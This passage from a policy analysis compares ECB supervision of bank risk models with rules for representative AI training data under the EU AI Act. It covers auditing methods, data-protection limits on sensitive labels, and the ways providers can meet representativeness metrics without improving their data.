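From 2016 the ECB checked how well the system worked. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) reports on 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, which produced more than 5,800 findings on every aspect of the models, about 30% of them high-severity. For loans to small firms and households, around 40% of the PD models had an explicit margin of conservatism. For about half, the bank claimed to have made cautious adjustments elsewhere, and the rest had no margin. Problems of representativeness were covered by 26% of the explicit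 PD margins and 80% of the explicit LGD margins.

Representative data was hardest to find for loans to large companies and other banks, which rarely default. Some banks' LGD estimates were not based on representative data or on actual losses. For these loans, the ECB made more use of limitations, which restrict how a bank may use a model or change the model's results. For example, it could forbid the use of a model for certain loans or raise the capital figure the model produced. A limitation takes effect at once and usually lasts until the bank has fixed the defect. The ECB can also impose obligations, which require repairs by a deadline, and it can withdraw permission to use the model if the bank does not comply.

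The review led to 253 decisions, of which 74% contained at least one limitation. The limitations and the model changes the ECB approved were expected to raise the risk-weighted assets covered by the models by 12%, or about €275 billion. Risk-weighted assets are loans and other holdings scaled by their risk. Banks must hold capital equal to at least 8% of these assets, so the increase would raise the minimum by about €22 billion. Representativeness accounts for an unknown part of that increase.

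The review's findings are relevant to how specific a data rule should be. Where the regulations leave banks free to design their own approach, the ECB often ordered them to document, analyse or justify it better. Where the regulations are more prescriptive, as with the calculation of default rates, the ECB was more likely to order a change, which could raise the capital requirement directly.

The fines have been much smaller than the capital. The ECB (2025) fined three Baltic subsidiaries of the Swedish bank SEB a total of €1.24 million because for 26 months they had no adequate method for calculating the margin of conservatism in some of their models. The ECB had told them to develop one and given them extra time. SEB says it has corrected the problem and that the effect on its capital has been in place since 2023.

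Other ECB fines were also for specific breaches. In March 2024 the ECB (2024) announced a €3.54 million fine on Crédit Mutuel for not applying minimum values that the ECB had set for its model results. That December the ECB (2024) fined BNP Paribas Fortis €10.4 million for misreporting its risk-weighted assets over 31 quarters, using models in which the bank itself had found severe deficiencies. In June 2026 the ECB (2026) fined Banque Internationale à Luxembourg €3.255 million for intentionally not applying its approved models to loans in default.

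When it fined these four banks, the supervisor could point to an instruction, an approved model or a false report, and not just to unrepresentative data. Violations of this kind are much easier to prove than a breach of a general standard.

### What carries over from banking

The most useful part of the system is the ongoing relationship between supervisor and bank. A bank needs permission to use a model and again to change it materially, so it has a reason to keep its supervisor satisfied. The classifier's provider will have a similar relationship with its notified body, but the provider of a hiring tool will usually assess itself. The scale differs too. The ECB's review took about five years and covered 65 large banks with specialist staff, while high-risk AI systems will also come from start-ups with a handful of employees.

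Banks also find out whether their estimates were right, because they see which borrowers default within the year. They must review their estimates at least annually and compare predicted defaults with actual ones. If unrepresentative data has made a PD too low, this comparison will eventually reveal the error. The classifier's provider can check only some of its results. Patients whose lesions the tool flags will have biopsies, but those it clears may not, so missed cancers can stay hidden. A rule could require the provider to follow up a sample of cleared patients after a year or two. An employer that uses a hiring tool never learns how the rejected applicants would have performed.

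Article 174 also has a target population that is much easier to measure, because it covers only the bank's existing borrowers, whose details the bank already holds. The bank and the inspector can read the reference data from the same file, while the classifier's provider must rely on someone else's estimate of how many adults have dark skin. But the bank rule leaves out everyone the bank turned down, and these are often the people a law against discrimination is meant to protect.

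Capital rules also serve a different purpose, which is to protect depositors and the financial system from a bank's losses. The ECB wants PD models to work adequately on every economically significant part of a portfolio, and its examples include region, industry, type of customer and past arrears, but not sex or ethnicity. Where justified, the EBA lets banks leave out the margin of conservatism when they use the estimates for their own decisions, so the margin may never affect the hotel owner who applies for a loan.

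Banks also have a clear way to be cautious, because a higher estimate of risk means they must hold more capital. The classifier's provider could lower the score at which the tool flags a lesion on dark skin, which would catch more cancers but lead to biopsies for more healthy patients. In hiring, neither direction is safe, because raising one applicant's score pushes another down the list.

A drafter can copy the sequence of a specific instruction, a restriction in the meantime, and a fine for disobeying. Suppose the rule requires enough cancers in the testing set to measure sensitivity on each skin tone to within 10 points, which takes 62 per skin tone, and the provider has 20 on dark skin. The authority orders it to find another 42 within a year. Until then, the provider must tell clinics that sensitivity on dark skin may be as low as 58%, the bottom of the range that its 20 cases support,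 and may not advertise the 80% figure. If it misses the deadline, the authority can fine it without having to prove that 20 was too few.

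## Checking a provider's claim

An order to find another 42 cancers on dark skin works only if the authority can check whether the provider has found them. Suppose the provider of the invented classifier claims that 1,000 of its 10,000 training images show dark skin, when the real number is still 200. An auditor working for a notified body or a national authority can check this claim at four levels. The table assumes that a trained assessor takes a minute to judge the skin tone in a photograph.

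| Level of check | Effort for the classifier | What the auditor learns | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the documentation | Hours or days | What the provider claims, and whether its documents agree | The claim itself |
| Testing a random sample | About 860 photographs, or two working days | The share of each large group, to within a few points | Small groups; whether this data trained the model |
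| Inspecting the full data | 10,000 photographs, or four working weeks | The count for every combination of traits | Whether this data trained the model |
| Confirming that the data trained the model | Access to code and saved versions of the model, and computing time | Whether the data and the product belong together | Small undeclared additions |

### Reading the documentation

Providers of hiring tools usually assess their own products, so documents may be the only evidence anyone examines before the sale. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) turns the Act's duties into a list of checks, divided into controls, which examine procedures and documents, and tests, which measure something. Eight of its nine data governance checks are controls, and the only test concerns encryption. The check for gaps in representation appears under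 fairness and is classed as a test. As worded, however, it covers whether somebody examined the data for gaps, so an auditor could complete it without counting any records.

An auditor who reads the file may notice that two documents give different totals, but will not discover that the provider made up the figure of 1,000. Honest providers may also have trouble at this level. Wang, Irion and colleagues surveyed 185 people in 24 EU countries who work on machine-learning products (*Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality*, 2026). Asked about their problems with data, 41% named a lack of documentation and 30% named bias. About 22% relied on scripts and tools built by their own organisation, which an outsider may find hard to rerun. Describing what they attend to when designing and collecting a data set, 86 named relevance and only 23 named fairness, although a missing group is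 easiest to notice at that stage.

Respondents who worked on fair representation were more likely to report biased data as an unsolved problem, with a correlation of 0.58. The researchers think that teams take up this work where the problem is worst, and they do not conclude that the work fails. The survey dates from November 2024, and the researchers recruited respondents through their contacts and online communities. Almost 30% of the respondents came from organisations with more than 1,000 employees, so the results may understate the difficulties of small firms.

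For *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, Wang and Groth (2026) interviewed 14 European practitioners in 2025 about how their teams would prepare for an audit. Most could produce some evidence, such as accuracy checks, basic records of data sources and examples of bias tests. Many admitted they would struggle to produce the full documentation, and one engineer could show only "what we tested last month". A data scientist at a bank spent weeks each year on a 200-page compliance report that explained the team's work in plain language, and joked that retracing a data set from source to final model would mean chasing "five different teams and seven different tools".

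No organisation in the interviews had a unified tool for assessing bias that would satisfy Article 10, and teams commonly used ad hoc scripts. The interviews covered only fourteen people, too few to show how common this is, but most of the technical staff worked for large companies, which ought to be the best prepared. A rule could at least require each provider to keep the script that produced its figures and the resulting table of counts, so that an auditor could try to reproduce the results.

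### Testing a random sample

The auditor can estimate the share of dark skin from a sample, without relying on the provider's figure. The formula for the precision of a sensitivity estimate also works for a group's share. If a group makes up 10% of the data and the margin is 2 percentage points, the auditor needs 1.96² × 0.10 × 0.90/0.02², or about 860 records. The size of the data set hardly matters, since the auditor needs 864 records from a collection of ten million and 796 from the classifier's 10,000.

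Exposing a grossly false claim takes far fewer images. If 10% of the images really showed dark skin, a random sample of 100 would include three or fewer such images less than 1% of the time. At the true share of 2%, 86% of samples would include three or fewer. Checking 100 images would therefore usually expose this provider in less than two hours.

A sample is much worse at establishing how many records a small group has. An auditor who finds that 2% of 864 images show dark skin can conclude only that the full set contains between 110 and 290 such images, which is too wide a range to settle a dispute over a minimum of 250. The sample would also contain only one or two of the 20 cancers on dark skin. For a group with a 1% share, a margin of error of 2 percentage points is useless, and reducing it to 0.2 points takes a sample of about 9,500 records.

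Checking combinations of traits requires an even larger sample. The 240 cells counted earlier for skin tone, sex, age, diagnosis and camera type would hold, on average, fewer than four of the 864 images each. Instead of estimating every share, the auditor can do something easier and test whether the 240 shares, taken together, match a known table or differ from it by more than a given total variation distance. Statisticians and computer scientists have proved that, in the worst case, the sample needed for this test grows with the square root of the number of cells. The sample needed to estimate every share grows in proportion to the number of cells. Going from 3 cells to 240 therefore multiplies the sample for the test by about 9 and the sample for estimation by 80.

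The easier question takes fewer records because the auditor can count how many pairs of records land in the same cell. Too many pairs mean the data is more bunched together than the known table allows, and this works even when most cells hold one record or none. But it tests only the data as a whole. If one of 240 equal cells is empty, the total variation distance is 0.4%, and a test that tolerates 10% will pass the data. To be 95% sure of seeing all 240 cells, the auditor has to draw about 2,000 records, or more if the cells are unequal.

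### Why the auditor must draw the sample

These calculations hold only if the auditor picks the records at random from a complete list, since a provider that picks its own sample can make it show any share it likes. Before the auditor draws any numbers, the provider should hand over a numbered list of all its files with a hash of each, which is a short code that software computes from a file and that changes if anyone alters the file. A provider that knows which numbers will be drawn before it submits the list can make a 2% data set look like a 10% one by swapping in about 69 borrowed photographs of dark skin, whereas it would need 800 if it had to submit the list first.

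The same weakness affects audits of a model's answers. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate that if a model exceeds the permitted gap between two equal-sized groups by one percentage point, its provider can pass a 400-case audit by changing two answers. They also cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta, the owner of Facebook, tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches, and deleted what the searches found.

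Their remedy is to have the provider answer many more cases than the auditor will use. The auditor then reads the chosen answers through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that keeps the provider from learning which entries the auditor looked up. To hide the same gap, the provider has to falsify many more answers, which makes it more likely to be caught on a case whose true answer the auditor already knows. The method adds little computation and requires no change to the model. An auditor could check group labels the same way, by having the provider label all 10,000 images and then reading a hidden selection of the labels.

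### Inspecting the full data

An authority that uses its power to see the whole data set can count every cell exactly. It can also find duplicates and discover, for example, that 200 photographs come from only 40 patients. Software can count the provider's own labels, and the auditor can check a random selection of them instead of labelling all 10,000 images by hand. If 800 of the 1,000 images labelled "dark" showed light skin, ten random photographs from that group would almost certainly include several wrong ones.

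Even an exact count describes only the data that exists on the day of the inspection. Several practitioners Wang and Groth interviewed could not see what had happened to the data before it reached them. An engineer said the team drew diagrams of the data's route only "when something goes wrong". When a person requests deletion, a team can remove them from the main table, but traces remain in older extracts and in the trained model. A provider may therefore show an inspector a different data set from the one it used without meaning to, and a dishonest provider could assemble a more representative one for the visit.

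### Confirming that the data trained the model

The simplest way to link a data set to a model is with a signed record. During training, software logs the hash of every file it reads, the settings, and the hash of the finished model. The provider signs the log with a digital key and deposits it with an outsider, who records the date. If the provider later shows an inspector different files, the hashes will not match. The log does not prove that training happened as described, because the provider controls the computer, but a dishonest provider must plan the deception before training, when it may not know what an inspector will look for.

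For a model trained on 10,000 images, the auditor can go further and repeat the training with the same data, code and settings. The second model will not be identical, because tiny differences in how chips calculate add up, so the auditor has to allow for some deviation. Many image classifiers start from a general model that another company trained on everyday photographs, and for these the auditor can repeat only the provider's part of the training.

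Repeating the training of a large language model would cost as much as the original run. A government that did this routinely would spend as much on computing as all AI developers together, according to *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023). The paper proposes cheaper checks, in which the provider hands over its data, code, settings and checkpoints (copies of the model saved at intervals during training).

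- The auditor repeats the training between a few pairs of checkpoints and compares the result with the later checkpoint.
- The auditor tests for memorisation. Just after a model has trained on a text, it predicts that text better than similar texts it has not seen, and the advantage then fades. Data that the provider claims but never used shows no such advantage.
- The provider derives the model's random starting values and the order of the data from a hash of the whole data set. If it later alters one record, the order no longer fits, so it cannot easily find another data set that would explain the same model.

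The main experiments used a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, or pieces of words. The memorisation effect also appeared in models with up to a billion parameters and grew clearer with size. The new checks used 1% of the data and added about 1.3% to the computation needed for training, not counting any repeated stretches. They exposed records that spliced two training runs together, and could tell an honest stretch of training from one in which the developer had skipped 5% of the data it claimed to have used. The classifier's provider makes the same kind of false claim when it lists 800 photographs, or 8% of its data, that it never used in training.

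A provider could evade the checks by adding a modest amount of undeclared data in a few stretches of training, though an addition that small would barely change a group's share. The experiments covered only language models, and the tests may need adjusting for image models, which typically train on less data, repeated many times. The tests do not work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own actions, because nobody knows the data in advance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) suggests an alternative called membership inference, a method for trying to tell from a model's answers alone whether a particular record was in its training data.

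### Proving a share without showing the data

Choi and colleagues' method also requires the provider to reveal its data, code and model to the auditor. Duddu, Das and colleagues (2023) looked for ways to prove a group's share of the data while keeping the records secret, in *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*.

In the first, the auditor trains many small models on data with known shares, such as 20%, 50% and 80% women, and then trains another model to predict the share from a model's parameters. The provider submits its own model's parameters, and the auditor uses the predictor to judge whether the training data had the required share. The researchers tried this on models including one that estimates age from hand X-rays. The auditor needs comparable data of its own, which may be hard to find for the groups whose representation is a concern.

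The second is cryptographic. The provider splits every number in its data into two parts that look random, and sends each part to a different company. For example, it could split a 1 into 37 and 64, which add up to 101, because both companies keep only the last two digits of any sum. Each company adds up its own parts for all the images. Combining the two totals gives the number of images of dark skin, without either company seeing a record. The companies then train the model on the same split data, which ties the count to the model.

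Duddu and colleagues found that the recogniser alone can make too many mistakes and that the cryptographic method alone takes a lot of computation, so they combined them. The auditor can set the recogniser to wrongly accept only 5% of providers, and let those it rejects ask for the cryptographic check. Or the auditor can limit wrongful rejections to 5% and spot-check the providers that pass. Neither version solves the labelling problem, because the cryptographic method counts the labels that the provider entered. If 800 of those labels were false, the proof would still be valid, but the share it confirmed would be wrong.

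Newer work relies on zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the provider first commits to a data set and a model, and proves that it trained the model on that data. Auditors can later request calculations on the hidden data, which could include a count of each group. The survey also covers Confidential-PROFITT, which lets a developer prove that it trained a model under fairness constraints, but only for decision trees, which are simple models that work through a series of questions.

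According to the survey, researchers are beginning to formalise and prototype proofs of training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies them to fine-tuning, which is only the last part of a language model's training, and ties the proof to records of where the data came from. It warns that verifying the training means little without credible claims about the data. Signed logs, hidden samples and a repeated training run are practical now for a classifier trained on 10,000 images. For large models, the memorisation checks are computationally feasible but expose trade secrets, and zero-knowledge proofs of a full training run are still a research goal.

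### The personal data an auditor needs

All of this requires someone to know which group each person belongs to. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits processing data on ethnicity, religion, health, sexual orientation and certain other traits (list reproduced in Council of European Dentists, 2026). Sex and age are not on the list, so a provider can count women over 60 under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

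The classifier's provider may also avoid the prohibition for skin tone. If nobody can trace a close-up of a mole to a patient, it is not personal data, but an assessor can still judge the skin tone from it. A hiring tool is harder to check, because a CV identifies its author and seldom states the author's ethnicity.

Article 10(5) of the original AI Act allowed providers of high-risk systems, as an exception, to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's amending regulation deleted that paragraph and moved its contents to a new Article 4a. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 4a extends the permission to providers of other AI systems and models, and to deployers, the organisations that use a system. The legislators gave the example of software that scores applications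 for permits. Article 4a does not require these newly covered organisations to look for bias.

The conditions, as set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, are the same for everyone:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects it with up-to-date measures, such as replacing names with codes.
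- It controls and documents access, and only authorised people see the data.
- It does not transmit the data to other parties or let them access it.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

These conditions protect the people in the data, but some of them make outside checks harder. The ban on access by other parties seems to rule out a check by a hospital or a private auditor, though probably not by an authority, which has its own power to see the data. Because of the duty to delete, an inspector who arrives two years later may find the provider's table of counts but no labels to recount. The permission also covers the search for bias under Article 10(2), while the duty to have representative data is in Article 10(3). A provider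 can argue that a missing group is itself a bias, but the text does not settle this.

Broadening the permission would meet resistance. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities recommended in January 2026 that such processing remain strictly necessary and clearly limited in scope. The digital rights network EDRi complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the amendments weaken or complicate the safeguards for sensitive data. Attestation could ease the conflict, because the auditor would learn that a share met the requirement but nothing about any person. A lawyer would still have to decide whether a company that holds a random-looking half of each record has accessed the data.

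### Guessing who belongs to a group

A provider without ethnicity labels may guess them from names or postcodes. The GDPR may still apply, because it covers data "revealing" ethnic origin, and the guesses can badly distort the count. Suppose a hiring tool's provider has 10,000 CVs, 200 of them from members of a minority. If its software recognises 80% of the members by name and wrongly assigns 5% of everybody else to the group, it will count 650 members instead of 200.

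counted as members = 0.80 × 200 + 0.05 × 9,800 = 650

The provider would report a share of 6.5% instead of 2%, and three-quarters of the people it counted would not belong to the group. It would still satisfy a rule that required 500 CVs. A larger sample doesn't help, because the number of mistakes grows with the sample.

An auditor who knows the two error rates can correct the figure by subtracting 5% from the measured share and dividing by the difference between 80% and 5%, which gives 2% again. But for small groups, a small mistake in the assumed rates can greatly change the result. If the software wrongly assigned 7% of people outside the group to it and the auditor still assumed 5%, the corrected share would be 4.6%, more than double the true share. Measuring the error rates requires some people whose ethnicity is known, so the provider again has to rely on Article 4a or ask for volunteers,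 who may differ from those who decline.

### Which measures an outsider can verify

How much an auditor has to check depends on the measure the rule uses. The ranking below starts with the easiest to verify and assumes that the rule names the reference data and that the labels are available.

| Rank | Measure | Check that an outsider needs | What remains open to dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ratio q/p for a large group | Random sample | Errors in the reference data |
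| 2 | Total variation distance over a few groups; Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic for age | Random sample | The same, and the choice of groups |
| 3 | Minimum count per cell | All the labels, and a random sample to test them | Borderline labels |
| 4 | PSI; Hill numbers of low order | Full data if a group is small | The treatment of empty groups; the order |
| 5 | Chi-square; Wasserstein distance | Full data | The effect of data-set size; the treatment of extreme values |
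| 6 | MMD; Vendi score | Full data and the same embedding model | Whether the embedding registers the differences that matter |

The classifier example shows why the PSI ranks below the simple ratio. From a sample of 864 images, the auditor would estimate the ratio for dark skin at between 0.11 and 0.29, all of which fails a limit of 0.8. The same sample would put dark skin's contribution to the PSI between 0.09 and 0.20, a range too wide to decide a case near a cut-off.

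A minimum count ranks only third, but it protects small groups better than the two measures ranked above it. A drafter who chooses it should also require the provider to label every record for the listed traits, as far as data protection law allows, and to deposit hashes of the files and labels on the day training ends. A provider that has to delete the labels later should first have an authority or notified body verify the count.

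## Meeting the measure without improving the data

A provider can meet a required measure without improving its data, even when an auditor confirms that its figures are true. Suppose a rule requires a population stability index (PSI) below 0.10 for skin tone, and a classifier's training data has a PSI of 0.18. The provider could comply by collecting about 800 more photographs from clinics with more dark-skinned patients, which could take a year. It could also get under the limit in an afternoon without adding any patients or reporting anything false.

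### Why a target stops being a good measure

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts that central banks in several countries had adopted monetary measures as targets, and that in most cases the measure's relationship with inflation then broke down. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its usual wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

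Developers can meet the measure without improving the data even when they act in good faith. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) describes how a valid score can stop tracking quality. Researchers first find that the score tracks quality in systems that nobody designed to score well. Developers then build new systems to raise the score, and the old relationship need not hold for those. Similarly, a low PSI in a data set that predates any rule probably reflects careful recruitment, because nobody had another reason to want one. Once the rule exists, a manager asks an engineer to get the PSI below 0.10, and the engineer picks the quickest standard technique, whether or not it improves the data.

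The damage depends on how far the measure can drift from the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that the law depends on the discrepancy between measure and goal, and that it is more likely to hold when very large discrepancies are not too rare. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. By this reasoning, a count of images is a risky target, because copying files can raise the count by any amount without adding information to the data.

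### Copying and deleting photographs

The provider could include each of its 200 photographs of dark skin five times, or delete photographs of light and medium skin until the shares match the population. The table compares both approaches with keeping the existing set and with collecting 800 new photographs.

| Data set | Light | Medium | Dark | PSI | Different photographs of dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
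| Existing | 7,500 | 2,300 | 200 | 0.18 | 200 |
| Dark-skin photographs copied | 7,500 | 2,300 | 1,000 | 0.04 | 200 |
| Others deleted | 1,200 | 600 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 800 new photographs collected | 7,500 | 2,300 | 1,000 | 0.04 | 1,000 |

Copying cuts the PSI from 0.18 to 0.04 and raises the ratio of data share to population share for dark skin from 0.20 to 0.93. The copied set also meets a minimum of 1,000 images per group. Any measure based on counts or shares gives the same result for the copied set as for the one with 800 new photographs, because the two have the same number of images in every group.

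An engineer might have a good reason to copy the photographs. Copying rare photographs, called oversampling, has much the same effect on training as giving them extra weight. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2024), Ktena, Wiles and colleagues found that oversampling slightly narrowed the gap between the sexes in a classifier of skin conditions and improved its performance. A rule should therefore let developers copy records for training, but should not count the copies when measuring representativeness.

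Public skin-image collections contain many repeats that nobody added to satisfy a rule. *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh, 2024) reports that the 10,015 images in HAM10000, a widely used set, show only 7,470 lesions. In Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of 16,577 images with skin-tone labels, Abhishek and colleagues used software to compare embeddings, checked the 1,425 most similar pairs by eye and confirmed 1,402 as duplicates. Some were exact copies, while others were cropped, mirrored or taken with a flash. Comparing file hashes would miss the altered ones.

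Repeats also distort testing. DermaMNIST, a version of HAM10000 with smaller images, has photographs of the same 641 lesions in its training and test sets, so a model can score well by recognising lesions from its training data. If the classifier's provider included each test image five times, its 20 cancers on dark skin would appear to be 100, and the apparent margin of error would shrink from 18 percentage points to 8.

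The remedy is to count distinct sources. For the classifier, these are patients and the separate lesions on each patient. The FDA's draft guidance on pulse oximeters similarly recommends at least 3,000 pairs of readings but no more than 30 from each participant, so a manufacturer cannot reach the total by measuring ten volunteers 300 times.

Deleting 6,300 photographs of light skin and 1,700 of medium skin, 80% of the data, brings the PSI to a perfect zero. The total variation distance is also zero, and every ratio is exactly 1. But the provider still has only 200 photographs of dark skin, and the model has 8,000 fewer examples from which to learn what a melanoma looks like on any skin.

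Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, trained a model to recognise COVID-19 on 58,499 chest scan images, and again on a subset balanced by deletion. They scored it in ten groups by sex and age with the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Balancing lowered the average from 0.784 to 0.728 and raised the worst group's score from 0.172 to 0.204. Deletion can therefore help the worst group a little, but here it harmed the others more, and the worst group's result was still very poor.

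A drafter can remove the incentive to delete data by setting a minimum number of records for each group as well as a share. With a minimum of 1,000 images per skin tone, the existing set fails for dark skin only, while the reduced set fails for medium skin too. Checking only whether any group's share is too low would not remove the incentive, because deleting light-skin photographs raises the share of every other group. The rule could also require a reason for each excluded record, much as European banking guidelines make banks keep every relevant observation when they calculate default rates. The FDA's draft recommends analysing everyone enrolled in a study, including people whose readings are incomplete.

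A diversity measure can help an inspector spot both copying and deletion, even though it makes a poor legal limit. If every photograph counts as completely different from every other, the Vendi score falls from 10,000 to about 9,300 after copying and to 2,000 after deletion.

### Narrowing the stated purpose

The provider can also narrow the target population without changing the photographs. If it rewrites its instructions to limit the tool to adults with light or medium skin, the target population becomes two-thirds light and one-third medium. The 9,800 photographs of those two groups then have a PSI of 0.05.

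Narrowing a tool's stated purpose is often the right thing to do. A warning that nobody has tested a tool on dark skin is useful to a doctor, and product regulation depends on such limits. The FDA's draft, for example, recommends extra data on children under 12 only for oximeters intended for them. Narrowing becomes a problem when clinics keep using the classifier on everyone. Under the AI Act, an inspector could object if the provider still advertised it for all adults, but a clinic that ignored the restriction in the instructions would not change the purpose on paper.

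A rule can tie the tool's purpose to actual sales and use. The provider would have to report where it sells the tool and check skin tones each year in a random sample of the photographs clinics submit. If 10% of the sampled photographs showed dark skin, the provider would have to meet the data requirements for dark skin or make the software refuse to score those photographs. Refusal would leave some patients without the tool, but a hospital would know about the restriction before buying.

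### Merging or redrawing categories

Reporting medium and dark skin as one group lowers the classifier's PSI from 0.18 to 0.10, as an earlier calculation showed. Researchers often merge groups for convenience. For a hospital database, *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) used an "Other" category that included Asian and Hispanic patients, people who declined to answer and people of unknown ethnicity. A hospital could replace every Asian patient in such a data set with a patient of unknown ethnicity and still report the same share for "Other".

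Finer categories are better for checking results but not always for training. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (2022) trained models with Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders labelled as one group, two groups, or more than ten groups, such as Hmong and Cambodian. It measured the gaps between the finest groups each time, and training with the finest labels did not always give the smallest gap. A rule can therefore fix the categories for counting and testing and let developers choose others for training.

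Moving the boundary between categories can have as much effect as merging them. If the provider relabelled 800 of its darker "medium" photographs as "dark", it would have 1,000 dark ones, matching the population share. This would be hard to challenge because honest labellers often disagree too. Among the 1,425 near-identical pairs of images in Fitzpatrick17k, 803 had different skin-tone labels, and in 199 of those the labels were more than one type apart on the six-type scale.

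The FDA's 2013 guidance, as quoted by Sleep Review, referred only to "darkly pigmented" people, while its 2025 draft sets cut-offs on the Monk scale (shades 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10) and recommends that each group be at least 40% male and 40% female. At least half the people in the darkest group should also have very dark skin as measured by an instrument (an individual typology angle of −50° or lower). This would prevent a manufacturer from filling that group with people from its lighter end. A rule for the classifier could copy this design if the reference data used the same scale.

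If a regulation lists fixed categories, a provider may stop looking for problems outside them. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) used software to sort chest X-rays by visual features and found groups in which a classifier was right less than 60% of the time, compared with about 90% in most groups. Sorting by recorded traits, such as sex, age and ethnicity, had not revealed these groups. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) also found larger gaps in groups discovered this way, with accuracy between 0.61 and 0.92, though some of that spread may reflect how common the disease was in each group. A drafter could therefore combine a fixed list with a duty to search for other groups in which the model performs poorly, and review the list every few years.

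### Filling gaps with synthetic records

A provider with too few photographs of lesions on dark skin can produce a thousand more with an image generator. Article 4a of the AI Act gives synthetic data priority over sensitive personal data when it can correct bias effectively.

Whitney and Norman (2024), in *Real Risks of Fake Data*, use "diversity-washing" to describe synthetic records that appear to answer a valid criticism of a data set but do so only superficially. One of their examples is FaceSynthetics, a Microsoft collection of 100,000 computer-generated faces. Software varied the hair, expression and clothing, but the underlying faces came from 511 scans of real people. Only 30 of these people were Black men, and several other groups, including Black women, had even fewer scans. Commercial software they tried also returned mostly white faces when they asked it to randomise race, although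 the sexes were balanced. These examples show that a large data set can be based on very few people, but Whitney and Norman did not measure whether models trained on such faces perform worse.

Later experiments show that synthetic images can help considerably. Ktena and colleagues trained a skin-condition classifier on American photographs, with at most 100 from the under-represented sex in one version. Adding generated images raised its sensitivity to three kinds of skin cancer by a relative 27% on similar American cases and 64% on Australian ones. But the generator was also trained on unlabelled photographs from Australia and Colombia, so part of the gain may have come from real images that the classifier never saw. Extra real images cannot be the whole explanation, because generated X-rays also improved a chest classifier when it and the generator were trained on essentially the same images.

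Ibrahim and colleagues found that the method matters as much as the images. They generated 40,000 chest scans, 2,000 for each combination of sex, age group and diagnosis, and used them in two ways:

- When they mixed the scans with real ones, the model did better than one trained on all the real data only once the mixture contained about 20,000 real images. With 500 real images, adding the synthetic ones made it worse.
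- When they trained on the synthetic scans first and then fine-tuned on just 585 real ones, the average score rose to 0.83 and the worst group's to 0.52, against 0.784 and 0.172 for all the real data alone.

Besides the 585 images, the generator had learned from 62,829 other real scans. A provider with 200 photographs of dark skin and no access to anyone else's would be in a much weaker position. The generator was also unreliable at producing the patients requested. A separate model recognised the intended age group in only about a third of the images, compared with the fifth expected from guessing among the five groups. Age may be hard to read from a chest scan, but a regulator counting those images by their labels could not be sure they showed the intended age groups.

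Scores can improve for every group while the gap between groups stays the same. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) reports that training first on synthetic chest X-rays improved results for every group. The gap between groups defined by sex and ethnicity stayed at 0.149 on one data set, though it narrowed from 0.051 to 0.038 on another. *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance* reports a more favourable result, with a gap by race of about 0.014 for models trained on synthetic images and 0.030 to 0.075 for those trained on real ones.

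A ban on synthetic records would therefore deprive patients of a useful technique. Ktena and colleagues want these records tagged and used to complement real data collection. A rule could require the provider to label each synthetic record, exclude it from the minimum counts, and state how many real patients from each group the generator learned from. Testing should use real patients, although Ibrahim and colleagues found a narrower use for synthetic tests. Their synthetic test ranked the ten groups in the same order as a large real test, but a small real test gave more accurate scores for groups with plenty of cases. A provider could use a synthetic test to find out which group needs more photographs, but not to prove a sensitivity of 80%.

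### Matching the remedy to the measure

A rule that relies on one measure encourages the provider to take any shortcut that measure permits, so the remedies work best in combination. They also depend on how the audit is done. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) shows that samples chosen by the audited firm can look representative and still mislead, and that larger samples drawn by the auditor reduce this risk.

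| Measure | How a provider can meet it without better data | Drafting remedy |
|---|---|---|
| PSI, total variation distance, chi-square, ratio q/p | Copying scarce records; deleting plentiful ones; merging groups | Count distinct patients; set minimums as well as shares; fix the categories in the rule |
| Minimum count per cell | Copying; adding synthetic records; moving borderline cases into the group | Count distinct patients; label synthetic records and exclude them; fix the scale and its cut-offs |
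| Kolmogorov–Smirnov, Wasserstein | Deleting patients of over-represented ages | Set a minimum for each age band; require a reason for every exclusion |
| Hill number | Copying; deleting; moving category boundaries | Count distinct patients; fix the categories; set minimums |
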